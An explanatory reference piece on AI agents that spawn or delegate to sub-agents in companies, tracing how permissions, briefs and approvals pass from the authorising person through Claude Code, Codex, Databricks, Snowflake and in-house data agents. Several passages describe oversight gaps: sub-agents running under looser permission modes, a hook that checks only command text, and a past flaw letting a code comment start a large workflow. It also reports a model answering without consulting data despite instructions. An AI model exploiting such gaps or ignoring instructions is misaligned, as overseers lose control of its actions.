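# AI agents that create sub-agents in companies, and how their actions are tied to the person who authorised them

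## What it means for an agent to create other agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps using software tools. Some agents can also pass part of their task to another agent. Suppose an accountant asks the assistant in the company's business software to check last month's invoices. The assistant picks a second agent, the Invoice Reconciler, which a colleague built some time ago. It writes the agent a short brief and uses the result in its answer. While carrying out the brief, the Invoice Reconciler corrects an entry in the accounts. It does not ask the accountant first, because the colleague approved such corrections in advance. The accountant asked for the invoices to be checked, but did not write the brief that led to the correction and may not know that the Invoice Reconciler exists.

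The example is an ordinary one, and follows *Delegation & Sub-Agents*, the guide to Operator, an assistant for business records. In March, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, listed seven coding products that offer sub-agents. A company that uses such products needs to know what still connects an action by the last sub-agent in a chain to the person who authorised the first agent.

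### Agents, tool calls and hand-overs

The assistant is an agent because it works in a loop. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, the model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools it has, observes the outcome, and starts again. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop by turning the model's output into actions and feeding the outcomes back as new input. Further software, called the scaffold, adds particular tools, a memory or a connection to some service. A model that answers a single prompt has no loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

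A tool call is one action within the loop. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, and software runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

An orchestrator is an agent that receives a task, divides it and hands parts to other agents, called sub-agents. (Products also call the orchestrator a "lead agent", "main agent", "root agent" or "supervisor".) A hand-over is the passing of a task or its result from one agent to another. The invoice example has two hand-overs, one when the orchestrator sends the brief and one when the sub-agent returns the result. The delegation chain is the whole sequence from the accountant through both agents to the corrected entry.

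A hand-over can look exactly like a tool call on screen. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, shows a delegation as a single line with the sub-agent's name and a few words about the task. But the sub-agent is running its own loop, which may involve dozens of tool calls that the orchestrator did not choose individually.

### Spawned agents, configured agents and tools

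Product documentation uses "sub-agent" for things that differ in a way that matters for authorisation.

Some sub-agents are spawned, meaning that a running agent creates them and nobody set them up beforehand. OpenAI offers developers an action, `spawn_agent`, that lets a running agent create another and assign its first task. In the example in OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a developer asks for a code review by three agents, one each for correctness, security and missing tests. The running agent then creates the reviewers and writes their instructions.

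Agents in Operator cannot spawn other agents in this sense. Its orchestrators can delegate only to agents that users have already built, each with a name, a description, instructions and a set of capabilities that a person switched on. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building company agents, also relies on staff to prepare agents. Before one agent can call another, someone must publish the second agent and open it to connections from other agents, according to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*. Even a "child agent", as Microsoft's *Using Multi-Agent in Copilot Studio* describes it, is a bundle of tools, knowledge and instructions that a human "maker" puts together, rather than something a parent agent creates.

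Sub-agents in Claude Code can be partly configured and partly spawned. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests that people who keep requesting the same kind of sub-agent, such as a security reviewer, define it once in a file. The file fixes the standing instructions and can restrict the tools. The orchestrator then delegates to the sub-agent whenever a task seems to match the description, and each delegation creates a fresh instance. So a person wrote the definition, while a running agent created the instance and wrote its task. Asking whether a sub-agent was spawned or configured therefore often means asking which of its instructions, tools and task a person settled beforehand and which an agent filled in.

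An ordinary tool has no loop of its own. It takes inputs and returns an output, and any planning happens in the agent that called it. Software labelled as an agent can still be a tool. The introductory example in Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, a guide for software developers, has an orchestrator with a sub-agent named Researcher, but Researcher's code only fetches search results from a web address and returns them. It is a tool by the test of Reid and colleagues because it contains no language model and no loop, although the same framework can also run real agents.

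### The tree of parents and children

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) defines these relations formally. Let A be the set of agents in a system and E the set of parent–child pairs. An agent *a* that has the capability to spawn may create a new agent *b*, which adds *b* to A and the pair (*a*, *b*) to E. When created, *b* receives a role, a set of capabilities, a rule for what it inherits from its parent's memory, and a lifespan. The capabilities determine, among other things, whether *b* may spawn agents, exchange messages with other agents, or talk to the user. The role determines which tools and services *b* may access.

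Cai and colleagues assume that every sub-agent has exactly one parent. If every agent also descends from the main agent, the structure is a tree, and exactly one path leads from any sub-agent back to the main agent. In some products, the agent's name includes this path. In OpenAI's interface, `/root/reviewer/tester` is a tester that a reviewer created, and the main agent created the reviewer.

Two limits of the model matter for questions of authority. The tree records which agent created which, and this can differ from which agent instructs which. In Claude Code, a sub-agent with the messaging tool can wake a finished agent that it did not create. In an interactive session, the woken agent then reports to the sub-agent that woke it. The tree also begins at the main agent and leaves out the accountant, so even a perfect record of it would not explain the step from the accountant to the main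 agent.

### Choices at the moment of creation

A person or a system has to decide whether a sub-agent is worth creating. In May 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, created sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. By September, OpenAI had given ChatGPT a setting called Ultra, at which it could delegate without being asked when parallel work would clearly improve speed or quality. At most other settings, the user still had to ask. In Operator, delegation is off until someone turns it on for a given agent, which then delegates without being told to.

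The next choice is how much context, the text the model works from, to give the child. In the model of Cai and colleagues, a child inherits all of its parent's memory, a part that the parent selects, or none. In the coding products, it usually inherits none. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the guide to an agent named Hermes, has a section headed "Subagents Know Nothing". The parent fills in two fields, a goal and some context, and the child sees none of the earlier conversation. Nous Research gives "Fix the error" as an example of a bad brief, since the child can't tell which error is meant. A good brief names the file, the line, the error message and the likely cause.

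Sub-agents do start with some context. Hermes gives them the project's instruction files where it finds them, and Claude Code gives most sub-agents these files and a snapshot of the state of the code. Operator's sub-agents inherit the orchestrator's connection to the business data. None of them receives the conversation in which the person explained what they wanted.

Hermes has a command for reviewing finished work that passes on the last ten messages between user and assistant, without the output of tools. Claude Code has a type of sub-agent, the fork, that starts with the entire conversation and the same instructions and tools as its parent. Anthropic recommends forks for tasks where any other sub-agent would need too much background.

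A fork starts with the parent's whole conversation, so it loses no information at the start. The argument for starting a sub-agent fresh instead is that long conversations make models less reliable. OpenAI uses the term "context pollution" for useful information getting buried under logs and search results. Sub-agents keep that clutter out of the main conversation by returning very little to it. Hermes sub-agents return a summary to the parent, and even a fork returns only its final result.

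Sub-agents vary in how long they last. Cai and colleagues separate one-time sub-agents, created for a single or bounded task, from persistent ones with long-running duties. Claude Code's built-in sub-agents for exploring code and for planning run once and cannot be resumed. Most of its others can be resumed later with their full history, and a custom sub-agent can keep a folder of notes between conversations. Hermes by default limits each sub-agent to 250 rounds of tool use. Cloudflare's sub-agents, which are meant for things like a user's chats or projects, are the most persistent of these. Each has its own database and a name that always leads back to the same sub-agent. It can also schedule work for itself, so it may well act long after anyone last asked it for something.

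The products set different limits on how far the tree of agents may grow, and those limits do not all measure the same quantity.

| Product | Documentation | Layers of sub-agents, by default | Number of sub-agents, by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | *Delegation & Sub-Agents* | 1 | 5 per delegation step |
| Codex, May 2026 | OpenAI | 1 | 6 open at once |
| Hermes | Nous Research | 1 | 10 at once |
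| Claude Code | Anthropic | 3 | 20 running at once |
| Responses API, for developers | OpenAI | no fixed limit | 3 active at once in the whole tree |

An Operator agent can delegate again later in the same conversation, so its limit of five sub-agents isn't necessarily stricter than Claude Code's limit of twenty. Claude Code and the Responses API also set no limit on the total number of sub-agents a run may create. The number multiplies when sub-agents can create their own sub-agents. In an example from Nous Research, each agent may create three sub-agents and the tree may go three layers deep, which allows 27 agents (3 × 3 × 3) in the bottom layer and 39 across all three layers.

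The limits have also been loosening. Anthropic once barred sub-agents from creating others, to prevent endless nesting, but now allows three layers by default. Nous Research and OpenAI justify their default limits by cost and the danger of runaway delegation. Neither mentions whether a person could still follow who did what. That omission is probably fair for a coding tool on one programmer's machine, but less so for an agent with access to a company's accounts.

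### The people behind a chain

The corrected entry resulted from other people's decisions as well as the accountant's. The builder gave the Invoice Reconciler its instructions and capabilities, and in most companies an administrator decides which agents and connections the staff may use.

OpenAI's workspace agents, which staff build in ChatGPT and share with colleagues, show how these roles divide. In large companies the feature is off at launch until an administrator enables it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. A builder then chooses the model, connects the agent to apps and shares it. The agent can run when a colleague asks, on a schedule, or when another program calls it. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes an agent built by the company's product team that answers employees' questions in Slack, a chat program, and can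 file a ticket when it finds a new issue. The agent's power to file a ticket comes from its builder, and the employee who asked the question may not have requested one.

The authoriser is the person whose request or standing setting gives a chain its authority. At first sight, the accountant is the authoriser of the invoice check. For the correction, there is a good case that the authoriser is the colleague who approved corrections in advance. Standing authorisation is permission given in advance for a class of actions, with no person asking for them at the time.

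Computer systems represent people and software as identities and check their credentials. A permission is what a system allows an identity to read or do. A token is a digital credential that records whose authority is being used, by whom and for what. A service account is an identity that belongs to a piece of software and has its own fixed permissions, regardless of who makes a request.

### Five questions about the link

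Whether the accountant authorised an action involves several questions, which it helps to consider separately because they can have different answers. The Invoice Reconciler might stay within the accountant's permissions but correct the wrong entry because the brief left out a condition the accountant had mentioned. Or it might do what the accountant hoped for, but use access the accountant does not have.

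1. Whose permissions does the action use? They could belong to the accountant, to the builder or to a service account. In the Agents API, a service for developers, OpenAI lets sub-agents inherit the connected tools together with the credentials for them.

2. Does the meaning of the request survive? The sub-agent usually works from the orchestrator's wording, and the accountant reads the orchestrator's account of the result.

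3. What did a person approve? Operator sends requests to change data back to the main conversation, unless someone has approved that kind of change beforehand. In Claude Code, no message from another agent counts as the user's approval of a pending request for permission.

4. Can anyone trace the action, and stop it? A developer who uses OpenAI's Agents API can look up which agent ran a given command. Getting from that agent to a person takes further records, and stopping the work means reaching every agent that is still busy with it.

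5. Who answers for the result? The accountant asked, the colleague built the agent and approved its corrections, an administrator may have allowed both, and another company sold the software. A complete log of the chain would show what each of them did without settling which of them is responsible.

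## How a chain of data analysis, query and chart agents works

Companies use data agents so that staff can ask questions about company figures in plain language instead of writing database queries. A short question can set off a long chain of work. The following example is invented, but each step has a counterpart in a real system.

### One question about margin

A sales director asks, "Why did margin fall in the northern region last quarter?" An analysis agent, the orchestrator in this example, receives the question. It interprets the question using its standing instructions and short descriptions of the agents and data it can use. The director did not specify the type of margin or the period for comparison, so the agent takes "margin" to be gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, and compares the quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

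The analysis agent then splits the question into three: whether discounts grew, whether costs rose, and whether customers moved to less profitable products. It picks these explanations from general knowledge of what lowers a margin, writes a brief for each, and hands the briefs to three query agents. Because the briefs cover only these explanations, the chain would miss others, such as an unusual number of returned goods.

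Each query agent works from its brief and from descriptions of the tables in the company's database. The agent that looks into discounts isn't given the director's wording or the other two briefs. It decides which table to read, which rows belong to the northern region and how to combine tables. It writes its queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and uses each result to write the next query. Its first query shows which columns record discounts. The second returns nothing because the table stores regions as codes. The third uses the right code, and the fourth checks the total against a different table. The agent then returns two figures and a sentence of explanation. The other query agents also run four queries each.

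The analysis agent now has three short results but none of the underlying rows. It concludes that discounts caused most of the fall, and asks a chart agent for two charts. The chart agent receives the figures and a line about each chart's purpose, and chooses the chart type, scale and labels. Finally, the analysis agent writes a summary from the three results.

One human request has produced fifteen machine outputs: twelve database queries, two charts and a summary. The director sees only the charts and the summary. There were also eight hand-overs, because each of the four sub-agents received a brief from the analysis agent and returned a result to it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of arrangement, where every hand-over involves the same agent, "centralised".

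Twelve queries is a plausible number. In *Introducing Genie Agent Mode*, Sun describes a similar question put to Genie, the data agent of Databricks, a company that sells software for storing and analysing data. A user asks what is behind a spike in reopened support cases. Genie confirms the spike, looks for causes among customers, products, categories and teams, and checks for a seasonal pattern. After eight queries it writes a report with charts. Sun describes this as the work of a single agent. According to Databricks' *Why A Frontier Data Agent Outperforms General Coding Agents*, a related product, Genie Code, averaged 8.3 tool calls per task on 401 tasks from employees' real work, some of them simple look-ups. It got 76.6% of them right, at an average cost of $0.55.

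### Databricks and Snowflake

Databricks also sells an orchestrator, Supervisor Agent, for companies that already have several agents. According to Databricks' *Use Supervisor Agent to create a coordinated multi-agent system*, staff must supply the sub-agents and can connect up to 50 agents and tools to one supervisor. They write a description of each, which the supervisor uses to route tasks.

The product has fourteen types of "subagent", but several are not agents as this reference defines them. Genie Agents, which answer questions about a chosen set of tables by writing SQL, are agents, and so are the custom agents that a company programs itself. Another type, the Knowledge Assistant, answers questions from documents. Staff can also connect a single table, a published dashboard or a function, none of which runs a loop. Connections to outside software through the Model Context Protocol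 (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to agents, also count as "subagents".

An example from Databricks shows why a company might want several types of sub-agent at once. One sub-agent returns rows from a database, and another returns passages from a guide to varroa, a mite that infests honeybees. The supervisor combines the two into one answer.

A supervisor can be a sub-agent of another supervisor. In principle, a supervisor with 50 supervisors under it, each with 50 agents and tools, would have 2,500 agents and tools available to answer a single question. The sales director's question would then pass through two supervisors before it reached an agent that reads the sales data, and each supervisor would decide where to send it next.

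When a request needs a calculation, every supervisor can also write Python, SQL or shell commands and run them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no internet access. The code can read but not change the tables and file stores that staff have connected to the supervisor, within the user's permissions. In the margin example, the analysis agent could write a script that calculates how much of the fall came from discounts. That would be a sixteenth output, which the director would also not see.

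Databricks' Genie also uses internal sub-agents, which customers do not set up. Databricks' *Pushing the Frontier for Data Agents with Genie* describes an employee who noticed that two dashboards showed contradictory spikes in the same product's revenue. Several agents searched in parallel for relevant tables, documents and dashboards before Genie began to investigate. Genie can use one model for planning, others for searching and another for writing code.

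Snowflake, another data platform, gives most of this work to one agent. *Cortex Agents* describes an agent that plans how to answer, calls tools, and then reviews the results, which may lead to another round. Planning includes resolving vague wording and splitting complex requests into subtasks. One tool, Cortex Analyst, turns a question into SQL using a "semantic view", a description of what the company's data means. Another, Cortex Search, finds information in documents, and every agent has a chart tool by default. A Cortex Agent could therefore answer the sales director's question with the same twelve queries, two charts and summary, without any hand-over between agents.

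One Cortex Agent can refer to another, but this does not create a chain either, because the other agent never runs. Snowflake's *Agent toolsets* explains that the calling agent adds the other agent's tools to its own in one flat list. References can go five levels deep and cover 25 agents by default. If two tools have the same name, the calling agent uses its own version. It also gets the tools' settings, but not the general instructions that the other agent's builder wrote. Suppose a finance team had told its agent always to report margin after rebates. An agent that borrowed the finance tools would not have that instruction, unless the team had also built the rule into the tools.

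### Data agents inside companies

Uber's finance staff use a chain much like the invented one, but shorter. Uber's *Unlocking Financial Insights with Finch* (2025) describes how the system handles a question about "GBs" (gross bookings) in "US&C" (the US and Canada). A supervisor agent receives the question in Slack and passes it to a sub-agent that writes SQL. The sub-agent looks up the terms in an index, finds the right table, checks the user's permissions and runs the query. If the database returns an error, the sub-agent rewrites the query. The answer comes back to Slack with details of the query and a link to a spreadsheet, so Uber's staff can see more of the chain than the sales director can.

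Uber's engineers test each sub-agent separately and test whether the supervisor picks the right one. The supervisor can pick the wrong one when a question is ambiguous or when two data sources seem to serve the same purpose. The engineers consider Finch good enough for the everyday work of most finance teams but not fully reliable. For executives' critical questions, they planned a button that sends the answer to a human expert for checking.

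OpenAI built a single agent for the same kind of work. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how staff in departments from engineering to finance ask it questions in Slack and other programs. The agent finds the data, runs the queries and writes the report. If a query returns no rows because of a faulty filter, it investigates and tries again, keeping everything it has learned so far in its context. By May 2026 the company's data platform had about 4,000 users and 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, which draws on an interview with Emma Tang, who heads the team. Every question still goes to the same model, with no routing between agents. The team first connected about 40 tools, but those that did similar things confused the model. Cutting the number to about 13 solved the problem.

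Most of the engineering went into the context the agent starts with. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, the agent finished a question about daily users in 82 seconds when it had a memory of earlier corrections, but was still working after 22 minutes without it. Each night, before anyone asks a question, a second agent, Codex, reads the code behind the tables and records what they contain, which takes five to ten minutes per table. The data agent uses these descriptions to choose between tables that look alike. So even when a single agent answers a question, the answer can depend on another agent's work that no user requested.

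AstraZeneca, a drug company, has gone furthest towards a large chain, although the account of it is a vendor's customer story. In the talk *Multi-Agent Architecture at Scale*, an AstraZeneca engineering director and an engineer from Databricks, the vendor, describe growth from five agents in a trial to more than twenty in production. Business teams build and own the agents for their own data, and a central team now runs several supervisors, including one for cancer medicines. The charts that Genie draws did not reach other programs such as Microsoft Teams, so the central team now sends each chart as a short specification, which the receiving program turns into a picture. The speakers also advertise a fivefold gain in accuracy from an optimisation tool, but that gain, from 10% to 50%, comes from a demonstration on New York taxi data and is not evidence of how accurate AstraZeneca's agents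 are.

Rakuten, an online retailer, instead used five agents that always run in the same order. *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues, 2026) explains that one agent retrieves the data, one analyses it and draws charts, and one writes the report. The last two suggest follow-up questions and prepare the settings for interactive charts. Each agent receives the output of all the earlier ones. The engineers considered using a manager agent to assign tasks, but thought it would be unpredictable.

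| System | Who prepared the agents | What happens when a question arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks Supervisor Agent | The customer's staff | The supervisor chooses among the agents and tools that staff connected |
| Snowflake Cortex Agents | The customer's staff | One agent chooses among its tools |
| Uber's Finch | Uber's engineers | The supervisor chooses a sub-agent |
| OpenAI's data agent | OpenAI's engineers | One agent chooses among about 13 tools |
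| Rakuten's platform | Rakuten's engineers | Five agents run in a fixed order |

None of these systems creates new agents. The search agents inside Genie come closest, since no customer configures them, but Databricks chose their models and wrote their prompts in advance. In the coding products, by contrast, a running agent may invent a sub-agent's role. In a data chain, a person has usually decided each agent's purpose, but no one has seen the briefs, the queries or any code that the agents write along the way.

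### Reasons to divide the work

One reason for dividing the work is to keep each model's context short, as in the coding products. Data analysis produces very long prompts. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Context, Different Agents* that a data agent's prompt could grow to fourteen times its initial size as results accumulated. In the margin example, each query agent returns only two figures and leaves out its failed attempts. The analysis agent has less to read, but it can't check those figures against the rows they came from.

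Specialist knowledge is another reason. The AstraZeneca speakers give the example of a question about a drug's market share in "A&Z". To answer it, an agent needs the meaning of A&Z (Australia and New Zealand), a list of the products that compete with the drug, and the names of the tables that hold the figures. The team that works on the drug knows all this and can write it into its own agent.

There are also organisational reasons to use a supervisor. Databricks' *Agent Bricks Supervisor Agent is Now GA* (2026) argues that staff with dozens of separate agents waste time guessing which one to ask, for instance whether the HR agent or the finance agent has the travel policy. A supervisor gives them one place to ask, while each team still maintains its own agent. At AstraZeneca, a team working on one drug is not allowed to see another team's data, so the company had a reason to keep the agents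 separate regardless of accuracy.

Companies also hope to save time by running sub-agents in parallel, as Uber does. This works only for parts of a task that don't depend on each other. The three query agents in the margin example can run at the same time, but the chart agent has to wait for them. Rakuten's chain took 23.8 seconds on average, compared with 15.2 seconds for a single agent. When the engineers ran the last two agents alongside the report writer, the average fell to 20.1 seconds, still slower than the single agent.

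### Tests of one agent against several

In the most thorough comparison, published in October 2026, Sourati and colleagues gave seven models 1,514 data analysis tasks, with the evidence spread over files, databases, documents and the web. Each model worked both alone and in an orchestrated version, where a planner split the question and passed the parts to specialists for jobs such as SQL or web search. A verifier then accepted the specialists' results or sent them back. The effect of orchestration depended on how the model behaved alone.

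| Behaviour when working alone | Models | Change in accuracy with orchestration | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the data before answering | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| Often answers without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Looks, but often gives up | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

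GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the tasks without using any tool, despite instructions to compute answers from the data. Orchestration raised its accuracy by 35 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash started from a similar accuracy but gained less than one point, so low initial accuracy alone does not explain which models benefit.

Sourati and colleagues tested whether the orchestrated version does better simply because it does more work. They used GPT-5.5 on a set of questions about large, untidy collections of files. Alone, the model answered 22% correctly. It scored 40% when the software rejected any answer until the model had used a tool, and 38% when the software also made it use as many model calls as the orchestrated version. The orchestrated version scored 73%. When forced to do more, the single agent typically looked at the data once and then repeated its answer. The planner helped because it requested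 particular pieces of evidence, which the specialists then had to supply.

The three strongest models lost accuracy only on tasks that combine a database with documents and web search, not on tasks limited to files or a single database. Much of the trouble came from the verifier, which approved 87% of these models' wrong answers. It could also be too strict with GPT-6 Astra. On a task that asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud, the model working alone answered correctly in four calls. In the orchestrated version, the verifier rejected a table because its label read "Fraud and Other", and after 41 calls the system reported that the question could not be answered.

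The same models also completed more of the steps the tests' designers expected, by 11 points, even as their answers got worse. A director who saw a sensible series of steps in the log of such a chain would have little reason to trust the answer more.

In Rakuten's test, by contrast, a five-agent chain did better than a single agent. Manoj and colleagues ran 300 test cases with GPT-4.1, and the chain passed 95.3% of them while the single agent passed 72.7%. The gap was widest in conversations with follow-up questions, where the chain passed 84% and the single agent 36%. The chain used about three times as many tokens, the units of text providers charge for, and cost about $0.08 per question instead of $0.03.

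The engineers built the single agent without a filter for harmful or irrelevant requests, which explains part of the gap and has little to do with the number of agents. Forty of the cases were such requests. Without them, the chain scores 94.6% and the single agent 75.8%. The chain's pass rate also stayed at 95.3% when the engineers removed the analysis agent, the report agent, or the two agents that handle follow-up questions and chart settings. The chain's advantage in accuracy therefore probably came from giving the retrieval agent its own prompt. Removing the analysis agent did lower the reports' quality score, from 4.52 to 3.38 out of 5.

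Rakuten's result also doesn't fit a pattern in the other tests. When Sourati and colleagues compared each model's results on each set of tasks, orchestration raised accuracy in 17 of the 18 cases where the single agent had scored 45% or less, and lowered it in 13 of the 17 cases above that. They note that *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* put the threshold at the same level. Rakuten's single agent scored well above that threshold, yet the chain still did much better. Rakuten compared one agent with several only on GPT-4.1, which is much older than the strongest models Sourati and colleagues tested, so the advantage may well not carry over to current models.

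*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a planner and executor pair on business software tasks, and its results suggest that the pair's advantage shrinks with a stronger model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair completed 74.8% of the tasks and the single agent 72.7%, but the pair cost 43% more. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 78.8% and 78.7%. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a single agent took about 40 seconds per report on failed industrial tests, while several agents took about 130 seconds and cost roughly twice as much. The single agent's results were also more consistent between runs.

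Databricks reports a far larger gain for Genie, which scored over 90% on an internal set of tasks, compared with 32% for a leading coding agent. But Genie also had a specialised search index and combined the results of several attempts at each question, so the figures do not show how much the sub-agents contributed.

A current model working alone would probably answer the sales director's question as well as the chain, and cost less, when all the figures are in one company database. The company might still build the chain if the sales, cost and product data belong to different teams and each team has its own agent.

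## Sub-agents in coding, customer service and security monitoring

Data agents mostly read data, so a wrong query can mislead a director but leaves the database unchanged. Agents in coding, customer service and security monitoring also take actions such as editing files, refunding customers and cutting computers off from the network. How a person authorises these actions differs in each field. A developer is usually at the keyboard while coding agents run. In customer service, the person making the request is often a customer, who has no authority over the company's money. In security monitoring, there may be no request, because an alert starts the work under a setting that someone chose earlier.

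### One request to fix a bug

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix an app that keeps logging users out. The orchestrator sends a built-in sub-agent named Explore to search the code. Explore has no editing tools and returns only its findings. The orchestrator then changes two files and hands the change to a reviewer sub-agent, which the developer's team defined in a file months ago. The reviewer finds three possible faults and spawns a verifier to check each one. The verifiers report to the reviewer, and the developer gets one summary of the review.

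The example is invented, but it uses sub-agents in ways Anthropic recommends. Explore is for searches that would otherwise fill up the main conversation, and a reviewer that creates one verifier per finding is Anthropic's own example of sub-agents creating others. In the example, the developer didn't ask for any of the five sub-agents that worked on the request. A developer can make Claude Code use a particular sub-agent by typing @ and its name, but Claude, the model behind Claude Code, still writes the sub-agent's instructions.

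The developer can stop an action in this chain. Sub-agents normally run in the background while the developer does other work, and when one needs permission, the request appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name on it. However, Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from every sub-agent except forks, so the others can't ask what the developer meant. A verifier that can't tell whether a one-hour session is a fault or a deliberate choice has to guess or mention the doubt in its report, where the developer will learn of it only if the reviewer passes it on.

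Most of the work in such a chain is easy to undo. Developers keep code under version control, which stores earlier versions, and Claude Code can give a sub-agent its own copy of the code to work in. Actions that reach beyond that copy, such as pushing code to a shared repository or deleting a live database, are harder to reverse. A sub-agent with the right credentials can do either from the shell, which it also uses to run tests. The developer's control therefore depends on which tools the sub-agent has and when Claude Code requires approval to use them.

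### How a Claude Code sub-agent gets its tools

In Claude Code, a sub-agent inherits the main conversation's tools by default, including its MCP connections to outside software. Claude Code removes a few tools from every sub-agent, including the one for asking questions. Sub-agents running in the background keep all the MCP tools but only a fixed set of built-in ones, which still lets them edit files, run shell commands and search the web. A sub-agent with the same definition can therefore have different tools in the foreground and in the background, usually without an error message.

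Whoever writes a sub-agent's definition can further restrict its tools by listing those it may use or those it may not. If the definition has neither list, the sub-agent can use every tool that passed the filters.

These lists work on whole tools. An entry meant to forbid only `git push`, the command that sends code to a shared repository, removes the entire shell. To block that one command, a developer has to write a rule in the settings, which then covers the main conversation as well as its sub-agents. A list can also allow more than intended. Anthropic describes one example sub-agent, "safe-researcher", as unable to edit or write files. Its tools are for reading, searching and running shell commands, but a shell command can also write a file, so the description is true only if the permission rules block such commands.

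For finer control, a team can attach a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can block the call. In Anthropic's example of a sub-agent for reading databases, the script searches each shell command for SQL words that change data, such as UPDATE or DELETE, and blocks the command if it finds one. The script checks only the text of the command, so it would not stop the sub-agent from running a saved program that deletes rows.

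A sub-agent in Claude Code can also have tools that its parent lacks, because its definition can connect it to an MCP server that the main conversation does not use. Anthropic suggests this as a way to save context, since it keeps the descriptions of the server's tools out of the main conversation. But it means that permissions don't always narrow when one agent delegates to another. As safeguards, Claude Code loads a connection defined in a project's files only after the developer has marked the folder as trusted, and it ignores connections defined in sub-agents that come with a plugin, an add-on that strangers may have written.

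### When the parent's permission mode overrides the child's

In Claude Code, an agent may have a tool but still need a person's approval to use it. The permission mode determines whether Claude Code asks a person before a tool call, and both the main conversation and a sub-agent's definition can set one. If the definition doesn't set a mode, the sub-agent uses the main conversation's. If it does, Anthropic explains that the mode that applies depends on the main conversation's mode.

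| Mode of the main conversation | What the mode does | Mode in which the sub-agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass permissions | Skips permission prompts | Bypass permissions |
| Accept edits | Accepts file edits and common file commands without asking | Accept edits |
| Auto | Has a classifier review actions instead of a person | Auto |
| Plan | Allows reading but no changes | Plan |
| Manual | Asks the person | The mode in the definition, unless that is bypass |
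| Don't ask | Refuses any action that would need a question | The mode in the definition, unless that is bypass |

Suppose a team defines a sub-agent for database work in manual mode, so that it asks before each command. If a developer runs the main conversation in bypass mode, the sub-agent stops asking. This is defensible because the developer's choice is more recent than the team's file and applies to a session the developer started. But the team may have chosen manual mode specifically to constrain developers who use bypass mode.

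A sub-agent can also have looser permissions than the main agent. A developer who works in manual mode approves every edit the main agent makes, but a sub-agent whose definition sets accept-edits mode changes files without asking. When one agent is in manual mode and the other is in accept-edits or auto mode, the sub-agent uses the looser setting. However, a sub-agent gets bypass mode only if the main conversation has it, and it can't make changes while the main conversation is in plan mode.

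Tool lists limit a sub-agent more firmly than permission modes do, because no mode adds a tool. A reviewer with only file-reading tools can't edit files in any mode. Shell access weakens this limit, because in bypass mode it lets a reviewer change almost anything the developer's own account can change.

### Workflows with hundreds of agents

In an ordinary session, Claude delegates a few tasks at a time. For larger jobs, it can write a program that starts the sub-agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* calls this program a dynamic workflow. In Anthropic's example, the agents look for missing login checks in every part of a web service that answers requests. One agent lists the files, and the program then starts one agent per file. For a service with 300 files, a one-sentence instruction would start 301 agents.

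The program controls what runs next and stores the intermediate results, so only the final answer appears in the conversation with the developer. Strictly speaking, the sub-agents' parent is now a script written by an agent, not an agent itself.

Claude Code runs up to 16 of these sub-agents at once by default and stops at 1,000 per run. Claude is also advised to aim for fewer than ten, or fewer than five on the Pro plan, unless the prompt calls for more. The developer normally sees a warning above 25 agents, but the run does not pause.

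The developer's main chance to intervene comes before the workflow starts, when Claude Code shows the planned phases and offers the script for reading. In manual and accept-edits modes, it asks for approval before every run, unless the developer has waived the question for a saved workflow. In auto mode, it asks only at the first launch, and a yes covers all later ones. In bypass mode, it doesn't ask. With the ultracode setting on, Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task, and auto mode skips even the first question. A developer using ultracode in auto mode could type one sentence and start dozens of agents without seeing a plan.

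Once a run starts, the developer can pause or stop it at any time but can't give it new instructions. It pauses on its own only when an agent needs permission or when the account reaches its usage limit. Anthropic advises anyone who wants sign-off between stages to make each stage a separate workflow. That is sensible, but the developer must decide in advance where sign-off will be needed.

Claude Code keeps track of which words came from a person. In auto mode, when the classifier reviews a sub-agent's actions, it does not count the script's brief as a request from the user. The word "ultracode" in a prompt starts a workflow only if a person typed it. Before version 2.1.210, the word also worked in a comment on a proposed code change or an automatic message from another program, once either had reached the conversation. Someone with no authority over the developer's account might therefore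 have started a large run on it by commenting on the code.

Soldani (2026) argues in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that Claude Code can now do more than one person can supervise by paying attention. The largest runs support this, since a developer who spent one minute on each of 1,000 agents would need almost 17 hours. In the bug fix with five sub-agents, a developer could still read everything, though few would want to.

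### Codex compared

Sub-agents in OpenAI's Codex inherit the session's sandbox policy, which limits the files and network connections that an agent can reach. A team can set a different policy for a particular agent. In one of OpenAI's examples, three agents review code with read-only access. In another, an agent that uses a web browser to reproduce faults can write to the project's files, and the only restriction on editing the application is a line in its instructions.

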